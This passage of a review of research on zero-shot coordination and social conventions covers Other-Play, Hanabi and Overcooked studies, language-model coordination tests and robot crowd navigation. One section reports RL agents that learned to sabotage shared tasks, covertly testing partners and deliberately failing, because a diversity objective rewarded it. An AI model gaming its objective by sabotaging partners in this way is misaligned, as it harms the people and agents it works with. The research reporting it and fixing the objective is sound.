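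Hu and colleagues posed a narrower problem, zero-shot coordination, in which independently trained agents must succeed at their first meeting. The agents' designers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on what the agents will do in a particular game. One example is cars from different manufacturers that meet in an unfamiliar traffic situation. The formal problem assumes that both partners have trained to meet strangers, whereas pedestrians have had no such training but already have a custom.

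### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate zero-shot coordination with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point and nothing distinguishes them, the strangers can only pick at random, and they average 0.1. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead, two players who pick at random among the other nine match one time in nine and average 0.11, while two who choose the 0.9 lever always match and score 0.9.

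The odd lever would be the better choice at any payoff above 0.11, because it is the only one that both players can single out, a focal point that depends only on the payoffs. Self-play agents don't learn to choose it, since two copies that train together can settle on a lever that pays 1. When Hu and colleagues ran the game, self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed when paired with agents from other runs.

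Their remedy, Other-Play, changes what the training maximises. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest *J*. Other-Play maximises

E [ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

where Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. The policy φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after one such relabelling, and E denotes the average over all of them.

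The symmetries of the lever game shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the 0.9 lever in place. If the agents plan to pull lever 3, relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine with equal probability, so the plan scores 0.11 on average. Relabelling doesn't affect a plan to pull the 0.9 lever, which still scores 0.9. Averaging over symmetries therefore removes the benefit of any arbitrary choice that the agents could have made only by training together.

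In Hanabi, the trainer shuffles the colours separately for each player, which makes it harder for agents to build a code on particular colours. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 alone, and the two changes together raised it to 22.07. Twenty people from a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The test was small, and even the Other-Play pairs lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, but the difference in scores was too large to attribute to chance.

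### Why symmetry cannot pick a side

Hu and colleagues give the choice between driving on the left and on the right as an example of a symmetry that agents have no good way to break. The corridor has the same symmetry. If an agent keeps right with probability *q*, a partner with the same policy matches it with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and a partner with the mirrored policy matches it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of the two is 0.5 for any *q*, so always keeping right, always keeping left and tossing a coin all satisfy the Other-Play objective equally well. The game's rules and payoffs do not specify which side people in the building have already chosen.

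When a safe option exists, Other-Play prefers it. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a game that can stand for a corridor with room to wait by the wall:

| | Right | Left | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Left | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents learn to keep right or keep left, and average 0 points when they meet agents from other runs. Other-Play agents wait, and always earn 1 point. Waiting is sensible among strangers who have no custom, but in a building where a share *p* of people keep right and the rest keep left, keeping right earns 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 once *p* exceeds 0.75. Where everyone keeps right, a robot that always waits earns 1 point per meeting instead of 2.

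Other-Play also requires the designer to list the symmetries beforehand. Forkel and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the agent for keeping its choices random during training. They proved that, for an idealised form of training, a large enough reward leads every run to the same policy, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries, listed or not. This makes separate runs compatible, though the policy they share is sometimes poor. Like Other-Play, the method cannot teach an agent to prefer the local side.

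Agents trained with Other-Play can also be incompatible with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which the players see each other's first choice before making the second. If they matched in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Each plan is optimal under Other-Play, but an agent that repeats will always fail to match one that switches. People would presumably repeat, because a success sets a precedent, but the Other-Play objective gives precedents no special weight.

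### Practising with many conventions

Another approach is to train an agent with partners who follow many different conventions, in the hope that some of these resemble people's conventions. Much of this research uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, carry onions to a pot and deliver soup. They earn a joint score and easily get in each other's way. In one layout, they have to settle whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise round a central counter.

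*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) counts two conventions as different only if an agent following one scores badly with an agent following the other. By this definition, two cooks who take different routes but never obstruct each other have the same convention. The method trains one pair of agents by self-play, then trains each further pair to score well together but badly with the earlier pair they are most compatible with.

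This objective rewards sabotage. A cook can put a plate in an odd place and watch whether the partner picks it up. If not, the partner must come from another pair, and the cook can lower the score by doing nothing for the rest of the game. Sarkar and colleagues call these tests handshakes. They remedy the problem by starting some practice games with a mixture of moves by partners and strangers, then switching without notice to ordinary cooperation. A failed handshake then no longer proves that sabotage will be rewarded. In a simple game where two players move along a beam, agents trained without the remedy deliberately stepped off in 16 per cent of games with strangers, while agents trained with it never did.

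Sarkar and colleagues then trained a single agent on the whole collection of conventions and tested it with 25 people. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Twenty of the 25 people matched the self-play convention more often than any other in the collection, but nobody followed it perfectly. The self-play agent's lower score was therefore not simply due to learning the wrong convention, and much of the new agent's advantage may have come from practice with unexpected behaviour.

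Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners, training agents by self-play in randomly generated layouts so that habits tied to particular squares would stop working. In a study with 80 people, these agents scored lower than agents from a rival method that had trained in the test kitchens. But people rated them as better partners, and they collided with people least often. Getting out of the way is useful with many partners, whatever their conventions.

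But varied surroundings remove only conventions that depend on them. "Keep right" works in every corridor, so self-play across a million corridors could still settle on it, or on "keep left". *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a game where two agents must go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an agent with many partners in many layouts, and had it learn to predict what would happen next. With new partners in new layouts, it scored about twice as much.

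In Overcooked, 73 people scored higher with this agent than with any of five alternatives, including Jha's and Sarkar's methods. The comparison left out the rival that had outscored Jha's agents in play with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports fewer physical conflicts in a 40-person Overcooked study with agents that had trained with a variety of imperfect partners. These results are encouraging for movement in tight spaces, but people in a game have little to lose from a collision.

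### Conventions that people bring to Hanabi

Many regular Hanabi players have learned a written set of conventions, so the game can test how people use established conventions, which these kitchens mostly do not. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much people get from hints beyond their literal content. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and compared this with how often such plays actually failed.

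Cards that human pairs played failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicted. Cards that pairs of simple rule-based programs played failed 0.6 points more often than predicted. The cards people chose failed 5.3 per cent of the time, while the cards that looked safest by that calculation would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time on the same turns, so people were not simply choosing the safest-looking card. The gap does not prove that a pair shares a convention, since a partner who tends to hint playable cards would also produce one. But the human games came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so shared conventions are a likely cause of much of the gap.

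*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 147,000 games from the same website into a standard test. The team trained bots to imitate the human players, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for drifting from human play. Researchers can pair their own agents with these bots for 1,000 games. In the two-player version, the bots average 22.76 with each other. A self-play agent scored 10.16 with them, and an Other-Play agent scored 13.91.

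The best entry on the initial leaderboard scored 21.04 without using any human games. Its method, Off-Belief Learning, first trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so that a hint conveys little beyond its literal content. Later stages add inferences one level at a time. Strangers can both understand a hint's literal meaning even if they share no private code. The corridor offers no such starting point, because neither side of it has a literal meaning.

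### Language models as partners

Agents based on language models are trained on human writing, so they might share human conventions from the start. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by leaving a light on or off, which doesn't affect the score, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed code for the light, the pair averages 0 points by using it, while removing the wall guarantees them 5.

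Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that there was no inherent basis for either code, then decided that "on" usually means cat. GPT-5.2 called it natural for "on" to mean dog. Many pairs of models scored well below 5. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy, because they relied more on the light without using it consistently. They did better when all of them received the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. Later models did not improve uniformly.

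In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results by having newer models write a program to play the game, test it against itself and revise it for up to two hours. They asked for a program that would work with independently written partners. In one Overcooked kitchen where the cooks have to form a convention during play, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with themselves and −81 in cross-play. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with themselves and 172 in cross-play.

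Chirra and colleagues also point out that the usual formulation of zero-shot coordination overlooks conventions that people have agreed on beforehand. In two-player Hanabi, they tested agents with the human-imitating bots and with another bot that strictly follows the basic written conventions:

| Agent | With itself | Cross-play | With human-imitating bots | With the rule-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
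| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a high reward for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program that had the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

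The self-play method here differs from the one Hu and colleagues tested, so the cross-play scores are not comparable. Rewarding randomness made agents from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they did no better with the human-imitating bots than agents trained by ordinary self-play. High cross-play scores are therefore not evidence that agents have found the conventions people use.

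Even without instructions, Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the rule-following bot, far more than any agent trained from scratch. The models could recall much of the written convention system when asked, so they probably drew on it. When given the conventions, they came close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. Unlike Other-Play, a language model can take in and use a sentence such as "people here keep left".

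However, the written conventions did not raise Fable's score with the bots that imitate people. One likely reason is that the instructions covered only the basic level, while Dizdarević and colleagues describe human players as mixing and adapting many techniques within a game. A building can have the same problem if its signs tell people to keep left but most keep right.

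## Learning the convention already in force

A robot that enters a building where people don't follow the signs can learn what they do by watching them. Suppose its designer knows that people there pass on one side 70 per cent of the time, but not which side. The robot starts by treating each side as equally likely to be the usual one. It then watches six encounters, and people pass on the right in five and on the left in one.

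If the right prevails, a pass on the right has probability 0.7 and a pass on the left 0.3. If the left prevails, these figures swap. Every pass on the right therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the right by 0.7/0.3, and every pass on the left divides them by the same number. The one pass on the left cancels one of the five on the right, which leaves

(0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

in favour of the right, or a probability of about 97 per cent. A robot that now keeps right can expect 0.69 points per meeting, while one that knew the prevailing side for certain would expect 0.70.

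Only the lead matters in this calculation, so 14 passes on the right and 10 on the left would give the same odds. The strength of the convention matters a great deal:

| Share using the prevailing side | Odds after five of six on one side | Chance that most of six go the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 to 1 | 26% |
| 60% | 5 to 1 | 18% |
| 70% | 30 to 1 | 7% |
| 80% | 256 to 1 | 2% |
| 90% | 6,561 to 1 | 0.1% |

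If the robot's designer knows that the country drives on the left, and believes that people also walk on the left in nine out of ten buildings in such countries, the robot can start with odds of 9 to 1 for the left instead of even odds. After the same six encounters, the odds are then a little over 3 to 1 for the right.

Much of the certainty comes from assuming that a convention exists. Suppose the robot also considers a third possibility, that people pick sides at random. Five passes out of six on the right are 30 times as likely under "most keep right" as under "most keep left", but only about 3 times as likely as under random choice. If the robot started by treating all three as equally likely, it should now give random choice a probability of 23 per cent.

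### When a count misleads

A robot that averages over everyone in a building can miss that two groups follow different conventions. If a hospital's staff kept left, its visitors kept right, and the two groups were equally large, the robot's count would end near 50–50, and it would conclude that there was nothing to learn. Yet it could have predicted nearly every pass from each person's clothes.

The rule, or its strength, can also vary with the place, as it does between open spaces and narrow corridors in Japan and Singapore. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists cultural, environmental, task and interpersonal context among the factors that can change which behaviour is right. A robot can keep separate counts for narrow corridors, wide corridors and open halls, but then it has fewer observations for each. With four kinds of place and two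 levels of crowding, six encounters for each combination add up to 48.

The arithmetic also assumes that the encounters are independent. If the five passes on the right came from five friends walking together, they amount to about one observation. The single pass on the left cancels it out, and the odds are even again.

A robot can bias its sample by taking part in the encounters it counts. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports a hallway study in which 69 per cent of encounters with a robot ended on the same side, close to the figure in the example. When the robot gave no early sign of a side, the person in effect chose, and the share was 76 or 81 per cent, depending on how the robot moved. When the robot signalled a randomly chosen side early, the share fell to 51 per cent. A robot that learned only from these last encounters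 would conclude that people had no convention. It can avoid this bias by counting passes between two people, at least where it is too far away to affect them.

Observations from one place can be a poor guide to another. Marpally and colleagues trained models on two older datasets to predict where a pedestrian will be up to 4.8 seconds later, then tested them on those datasets and on new recordings from four countries. The best of the newest model's 20 guesses missed the final position by an average of 0.41 metres on the older data and 1.06 metres for moving people in the new recordings. Differences in which side people pass on can explain only part of this gap, because the new sites also differ in crowding and layout.

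### A wheelchair that learned to keep right

In *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, Johnson and Kuipers (2018) had a robotic wheelchair learn where people walk in corridors by counting their positions. The wheelchair first explored buildings at the University of Michigan while its lasers tracked the people around it. The software recorded each person's position across the corridor, from 0 at the wall on their left to 1 at the wall on their right, and added one to the count for that position. Dividing each count by the total gave the share of observations at that position. The wheelchair's route planner then penalized rarely used positions, weighing that penalty against progress and the risk of collision.

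Measuring from each walker's own left avoids confusing "keep right" with "stay by the east wall". A person going north by the east wall and a person going south by the west wall both add to the count for the right. The result also applies to corridors the wheelchair has never visited. The software kept separate counts for doorways, and for corridors with people in different positions.

Johnson and Kuipers then ran the wheelchair round a figure-of-eight course for about 90 minutes with the learned preference and 90 minutes without it, among people who did not know about the experiment. Without the preference, the wheelchair's average position was 0.48, near the middle of the corridor, and it passed oncoming people on the usual American side in 25 of 42 encounters. With the preference, its average position was 0.66, and it passed people on the usual side in 54 of 61 encounters. The distance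 between the wheelchair and the people it passed hardly changed.

The planner that drove the wheelchair during the counting had no preference for either side, which limited its influence on the sample. This mattered because people in the corridors walked further to the right when the wheelchair did. The experiment shows that counting can turn a neutral robot into one that keeps right, but it took place on one campus in one country. Repeating it where people keep left would better test whether the robot learns the rule from people.

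### Adding observations to self-play

The wheelchair had to learn little more than a position across a corridor. Other conventions cover thousands of situations, and a handful of observations cannot show what to do in most of them. Imitation alone would therefore leave an agent helpless much of the time, while self-play would give it a complete policy that might belong to the wrong convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined the two. Their method trains each agent to make the following quantity as large as possible:

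*J*(π) + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

*J*(π) is the average reward that policy π earns with its training partners. The sum is over the observations, each consisting of a situation *s* and the action *a* that an agent in the existing group took in that situation. The term π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy would choose the same action. Its logarithm is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. The weight λ sets how much agreement with the observations counts relative to reward.

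The corridor shows how little agreement it takes. Under plain self-play, the slope of the score is 4*q* − 2, where *q* is the probability of keeping right, so the tipping point is 0.5. Now add one observation of a person keeping right, with λ at 0.1. Training pushes *q* up wherever

4*q* − 2 + 0.1/*q* > 0

and the tipping point drops from 0.5 to 0.44. A policy that starts at 0.49, which plain self-play would have taken to the left, now goes to the right. A second observation lowers the tipping point to 0.36. With a third, no tipping point remains, and training leads to the right from every start.

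Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a more general result about a convention's basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning reaches that convention. For keeping right under plain self-play, the basin is every *q* above 0.5. The theorem covers a simplified form of learning in which two agents take turns switching to the best reply to each other. It assumes that this process always converges, and that when one agent's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply moves no further from it. The observations are used only at the start, to replace the initial policy's actions in the observed situations.

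Under these conditions, observations never shrink the basin of the convention they came from, and there is always at least one situation whose observation enlarges it. To prove the second claim, we can start with a policy that leads to some other convention and replace its actions, one situation at a time, with those of the convention in force. After the last replacement the policy is that convention, so one of the replacements must have moved it into the basin. Observing that situation would do the same.

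The theorem does not cover the formula above, in which the observations influence training throughout. That influence can create stable outcomes that the original game lacks. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each scores a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The outcome is stable only if all five choose the same option. But if training forces one agent always to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and the split will last. Gradually reducing λ to 0 prevents this in theory, though a constant λ of 1 caused no apparent trouble in the experiments.

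One of these experiments used a traffic game in which ten agents drive around a grid, each seeing only its own surroundings. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 runs of self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained new agents with a few observations of an existing group and put one of them among nine of its members. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for a new agent to learn to drive on the group's side of the road. An agent that learned from the same 20 observations by imitation alone drove badly, because they contained almost no information about how to steer to a destination.

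In a language game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. There are 6,840 ways (20 × 19 × 18) to assign a different symbol to each landmark. Imitation was enough for a new speaker, who has only three symbols to learn. It failed badly for a new listener, who also has to learn to move, even with hundreds of observations. The combined method needed relatively few observations to train a listener.

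The last experiment used a stag hunt, a game in which two players can each collect plants for 1 point or catch a stag for 5 points each if they reach it together. Hunting yields few points unless the partner hunts too, and no agents trained by self-play alone learned to do it. Agents trained with the combined method often learned to hunt when they had a moderate number of observations of a hunting agent. These new agents therefore scored more with a hunting partner than two ordinary self-play agents scored together. Observations can thus help agents learn a higher-scoring convention as well as a compatible one.

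All this assumes that the existing group already plays an equilibrium. That assumption rules out most of the policies that would fit so few observations, but people in a corridor do not quite meet it. If 70 per cent of them keep right, a learner that looks for the nearest equilibrium will conclude that everyone does. In an ordinary corridor, the learner will overestimate how well keeping right works, but keeping right is still the better choice. In the corridor with the unfenced drop, where a block on the right loses 8 points, the same learner would keep right and lose an average of 1.7 points per meeting, when keeping left would have gained 0.3. Where mistakes are serious, a robot needs to know how many people follow the rule as well as what the rule is.

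### Learning from actions without their causes

Each observation in this method needs both an action and the situation that led to it, and the situation can be difficult to record. A French driver in England can see that cars stay on the left without knowing what each driver saw in the mirror. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) uses this example to introduce a variant that also learns from recorded actions alone.

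The variant adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the agent's actions from the recorded ones. The agent earns extra reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as recorded, so the mix of its actions comes to resemble that in the recordings. With six traffic situations in which a driver can go left or right, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible policies. If the recordings show drivers going right in five of the six situations, only 6 policies match that mix, compared with 20 if drivers go each way half the time.

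Recorded actions rule out some conventions but often cannot identify the one in use. In the language game, a list of the three symbols in use would narrow 6,840 possible codes to 6 but no further, because the list doesn't show which symbol belongs to which landmark. Two observations that include the landmark would then identify the code. The experiments are consistent with this. In a task where a speaker guides a listener to a target, 4,096 recorded messages gave no clear benefit when there was at most one complete observation, but a significant benefit when there were two, three or four. In each of three quite different tasks, there was some number of complete observations at which the variant did as well as other methods did with twice as many.

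A small or unrepresentative set of recordings can teach a robot the wrong convention. If every recorded walker kept left because builders had blocked the right side of the corridor that day, the discriminator would push the robot to keep left everywhere. Tucker and colleagues had a related problem with too few recordings, which they noticed because the agent fooled the discriminator while its self-play score got worse. In the corridor example the self-play score would not drop, because two robots that both keep left never collide. Tucker and colleagues also warn that the trained discriminator is good at picking out anyone who behaves unlike the majority, so somebody could use it to target or penalise people.

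### Separating the task from the partner

Some conventions apply only with a particular partner, and an agent that changes partners should not have to relearn everything else. An article from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a game in which two players place a red and a blue block on a small grid. Only Bob, who moves the red block, can see where both blocks belong. He might use his first move to show Alice where to put the blue block, for example by placing the red one directly across from that spot. Bob's task includes putting the red block in its proper place with any partner, but the meaning of his first move is a convention between him and Alice.

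Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built this distinction into an agent's network. A task module gives each action a probability based on the situation, and a separate module for each partner gives its own probabilities. The agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. During training, a penalty keeps the task module close to the average of the best replies to all the partners.

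In the corridor, half the partners might keep right and half left, so the task module would give 0.5 to each side and 0 to walking straight at the other person. Suppose a half-trained partner module for Ben gives 0.6 to the right, 0.1 to the left and 0.3 to going straight. Multiplying the two modules' probabilities gives 0.30 for right, 0.05 for left and 0 for straight, so the agent never walks straight at Ben, even though it has only begun to learn his side. After rescaling, it keeps right 86 per cent of the time.

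Shih and colleagues also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to the next. Twenty-three pairs tried to choose the same option from four without communicating, and partners saw each other's choice after every try. After five rounds they moved to new problems. Pairs did much better on their first try when a new problem had the same two good options as an earlier one than when it had a different two. This fits Lewis's account of precedent and suggests that a robot should remember what it did with a partner before.

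In computer experiments, agents with this design adapted to new partners faster than several alternatives in a choice game, the block game and a small version of Hanabi. Two of the design's assumptions suit a corridor less well. The agent always knows which partner it has, whereas a robot in a public building mostly meets strangers once. The design also assumes that a partner's choices in different situations are unrelated, though someone who keeps right in one corridor will probably keep right in the next. One remedy would be to assign a partner module to each building or city instead of each person, so that experience with one walker there helps with the next.

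### Changing sides without relearning to walk

A more recent method also separates general skill from the local rule. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) started with a navigation policy that turns random noise into a movement. Different noise can produce different sensible movements, such as going round a group on either side. The researchers left this policy unchanged and trained a second network to choose the noise. The robot could then learn to prefer one side while making only movements the original policy could produce.

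The original policy combined the behaviour of three policies from separate training runs. A policy built this way learned the side rules better than one built from a single run, presumably because the differences between runs gave it more ways of getting past people.

In a simulated corridor with five pedestrians, the robot learned to follow a keep-left or keep-right rule that it had previously ignored, and it reached its destination without a collision about as often as before. A physical robot achieved similar results after 500 practice trips among virtual pedestrians. A rival method that could change the movements themselves succeeded much less often than before while learning to keep left. The penalty for being on the wrong side was as large as the penalty for hitting somebody, so training could lead a policy that was free to move in any way to follow the rule at the expense of safety.

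But Nagahisa and colleagues gave the robot the rule through that penalty, so it did not have to infer the rule from people's behaviour. Six encounters may be enough to choose between the two penalties, while learning the new behaviour took hundreds of trips. It would therefore make sense for a robot to learn the behaviour for both sides before it arrives and use its observations only to choose between them. No real pedestrians took part in these experiments, so how people would respond is still unknown.

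### What vision-language models already know

Models trained on text and images may have learned many human rules before they observe anyone. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models follow these rules when nobody mentions them. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a model has an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road or fetching an object, and can reach it with or without breaking a social norm. The model gets a first-person view of the scene and writes a plan of action.

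GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised the second figure to 43.9 per cent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three, so current rates may be higher. Zhao and colleagues tried further kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro:

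| Added to the instructions | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the relevant things in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from a small model trained to spot norms | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

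Describing the scene without mentioning a rule worked almost as well as stating the rule. The model had evidently learned most of the norms already and mainly had trouble identifying when one applied. Supplying general norms from a database hardly helped, probably because the model still had to pick out the relevant one.

These results apply only partly to the choice of which side to pass on. Many of the norms in the test, such as washing a dish after using it, are not arbitrary, and a dirty dish in view is a strong hint. A picture of an empty corridor contains no such hint about left and right, so a model would have to know the local custom or watch how people there move.

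Two other tests measure skills this would require. *EgoNormia* (2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what a person in a first-person video should do and why, covering personal distance and coordination among other things. The best model in early 2025 scored 54 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for people. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) checks whether a model's answers about 60 scenes, taken from recordings of a robot among crowds, agree with people's. A model that misjudges where people are or which way they are going would also miscount how often they pass on each side.

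None of the three tests directly measures whether a model can learn which side people pass on locally by watching them. A test could show the model footage of people passing each other, ask which side a robot should take, and then repeat the question with the footage mirrored. A model that had learned from the footage would switch sides, while one that recognised the place and recalled its custom would not. The overhead recordings by Marpally and colleagues would suit this test because they cover both customs.

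## Moving through a crowd without freezing

A robot that knows which side people pass on still has to plan a path through a moving crowd. Planners used to predict where each person would go and then look for a route between them. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) describes nearly every study before 2010 as working this way. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) argued that once a crowd becomes complex enough, such a planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a needless detour. They called this the freezing robot problem.

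### Why the robot stops

Suppose a robot meets Ana in a corridor 3 metres wide. Each of them is 50 centimetres wide, and Ana is walking down the middle. The robot's planner predicts that she will go straight on, but allows for sideways drift with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. After *t* seconds, there is a 95 per cent probability that Ana's centre is within about 0.6*t* metres of the middle.

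The robot would touch Ana if their centres came within 0.5 metres of each other, and the walls keep the robot's centre within 1.25 metres of the corridor's midline. The space it must avoid therefore fills the corridor when 0.6*t* + 0.5 reaches 1.25, at *t* = 1.25 seconds. If they would meet more than 1.25 seconds ahead, the planner finds no safe way past Ana, even though two people of this size would pass easily.

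In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that better predictions cannot prevent freezing in general. He reviews several attempts, including more detailed models of how individuals walk and planners that hold the uncertainty at a small fixed value. These work while the crowd is sparse. He then supposes that the planner knows every person's future path exactly. The floor area is fixed and each additional path uses up some of it, so the robot's best remaining route gets worse without limit as people are added. Uncertainty about the paths enlarges the blocked area, so a planner with imperfect predictions cannot do better.

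A few people are enough to cause the problem. If Ana, Ben and a friend walk abreast down the same corridor, evenly spaced, they leave four gaps of 37.5 centimetres. The robot needs 50, so even a planner that predicts their movements perfectly finds no way through. But the gaps add up to 1.5 metres, so the three could let the robot past by moving a little closer together. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, a robot that did not expect people to make room drove into a wall while trying to avoid them.

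The exact predictions in this argument describe what people would do if the robot were not there. A planner that also predicted how people would respond to the robot would not have the same problem. So the argument is only against predicting people's behavior separately from the robot's.

### Planning for people to make room

One option is to assume that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot chooses. Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His planner instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everybody's paths together. It starts with the probability of each path on its own, then multiplies these by a factor for every pair of movers at every moment:

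1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between two movers, *h* sets the safety margin, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the movers are in the same place, 0.40 when they are *h* apart and 0.87 when they are 2*h* apart. A set of paths in which the robot runs into Ben therefore becomes very unlikely. A set in which the three friends move closer together and the robot goes past can become the most likely.

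The robot takes the first step of the most likely set, observes what people do and recalculates. If Ben has not noticed the robot and keeps straight on, the evidence of his movement gradually outweighs the assumption that he will make room, and the robot goes round him.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this approach over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the joint planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to its immediate surroundings failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

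Nobody told the customers how to walk, which makes this better evidence than a rehearsed laboratory test. However, a member of the team stayed within a few metres of the robot for safety, which the researchers think probably affected the crowd. People also have to see a robot to make room for it, and the researchers found that customers hardly noticed this one until the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

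### When both dodge the same way

Trautman's factor depends only on distance, so it does not favour either side. If Ana and the robot meet exactly head-on, the plan in which both keep right is as likely as the one in which both keep left, and the robot may choose one while Ana chooses the other. Expecting people to cooperate stops the robot from freezing, but the robot cannot infer from this which side they will take.

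*The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, describes two simulated robots that approached each other like pedestrians on a pavement. Each robot internally simulated its possible next moves to predict whether they would lead to a collision. The robots usually passed without trouble, but in 10 to 20% of trials they repeatedly dodged into each other's way. In one trial this lasted until each robot's fifth turn. Winfield's team had not yet worked out how the robots eventually got past each other.

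Such a deadlock could start when both robots are near the north wall and each predicts that the other will continue straight ahead. Both move towards the south wall, block each other again, and make the same prediction. Two identical robots with identical timing could repeat this forever. If they picked sides at random at each attempt, one meeting in 16 would still be blocked after four attempts. If both kept right, they would pass at the first attempt.

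Groups can also block each other without anyone colliding. *C-Nav* (Godoy, Guy and colleagues, 2020) simulated two groups crossing in a narrow corridor. The agents used ORCA, a method in which each repeatedly picks a speed and direction that will avoid a collision if the others do the same, and they got stuck in the middle. When they also broadcast which way they intended to go and took their neighbours' intentions into account, they formed lanes and got through. People don't broadcast their intentions to robots in this form, but a shared rule about which side to keep to needs no message when they meet.

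### Three ways to build in a side

A planner usually compares routes by adding up penalties for factors such as distance and closeness to people. The roboticist Rachel Kirby and her colleagues used this method in COMPANION, a 2009 planner that puts an asymmetric penalty field around each person. Where people keep right, the robot should pass with Ana on its left, so the field extends further from her right shoulder than from her left.

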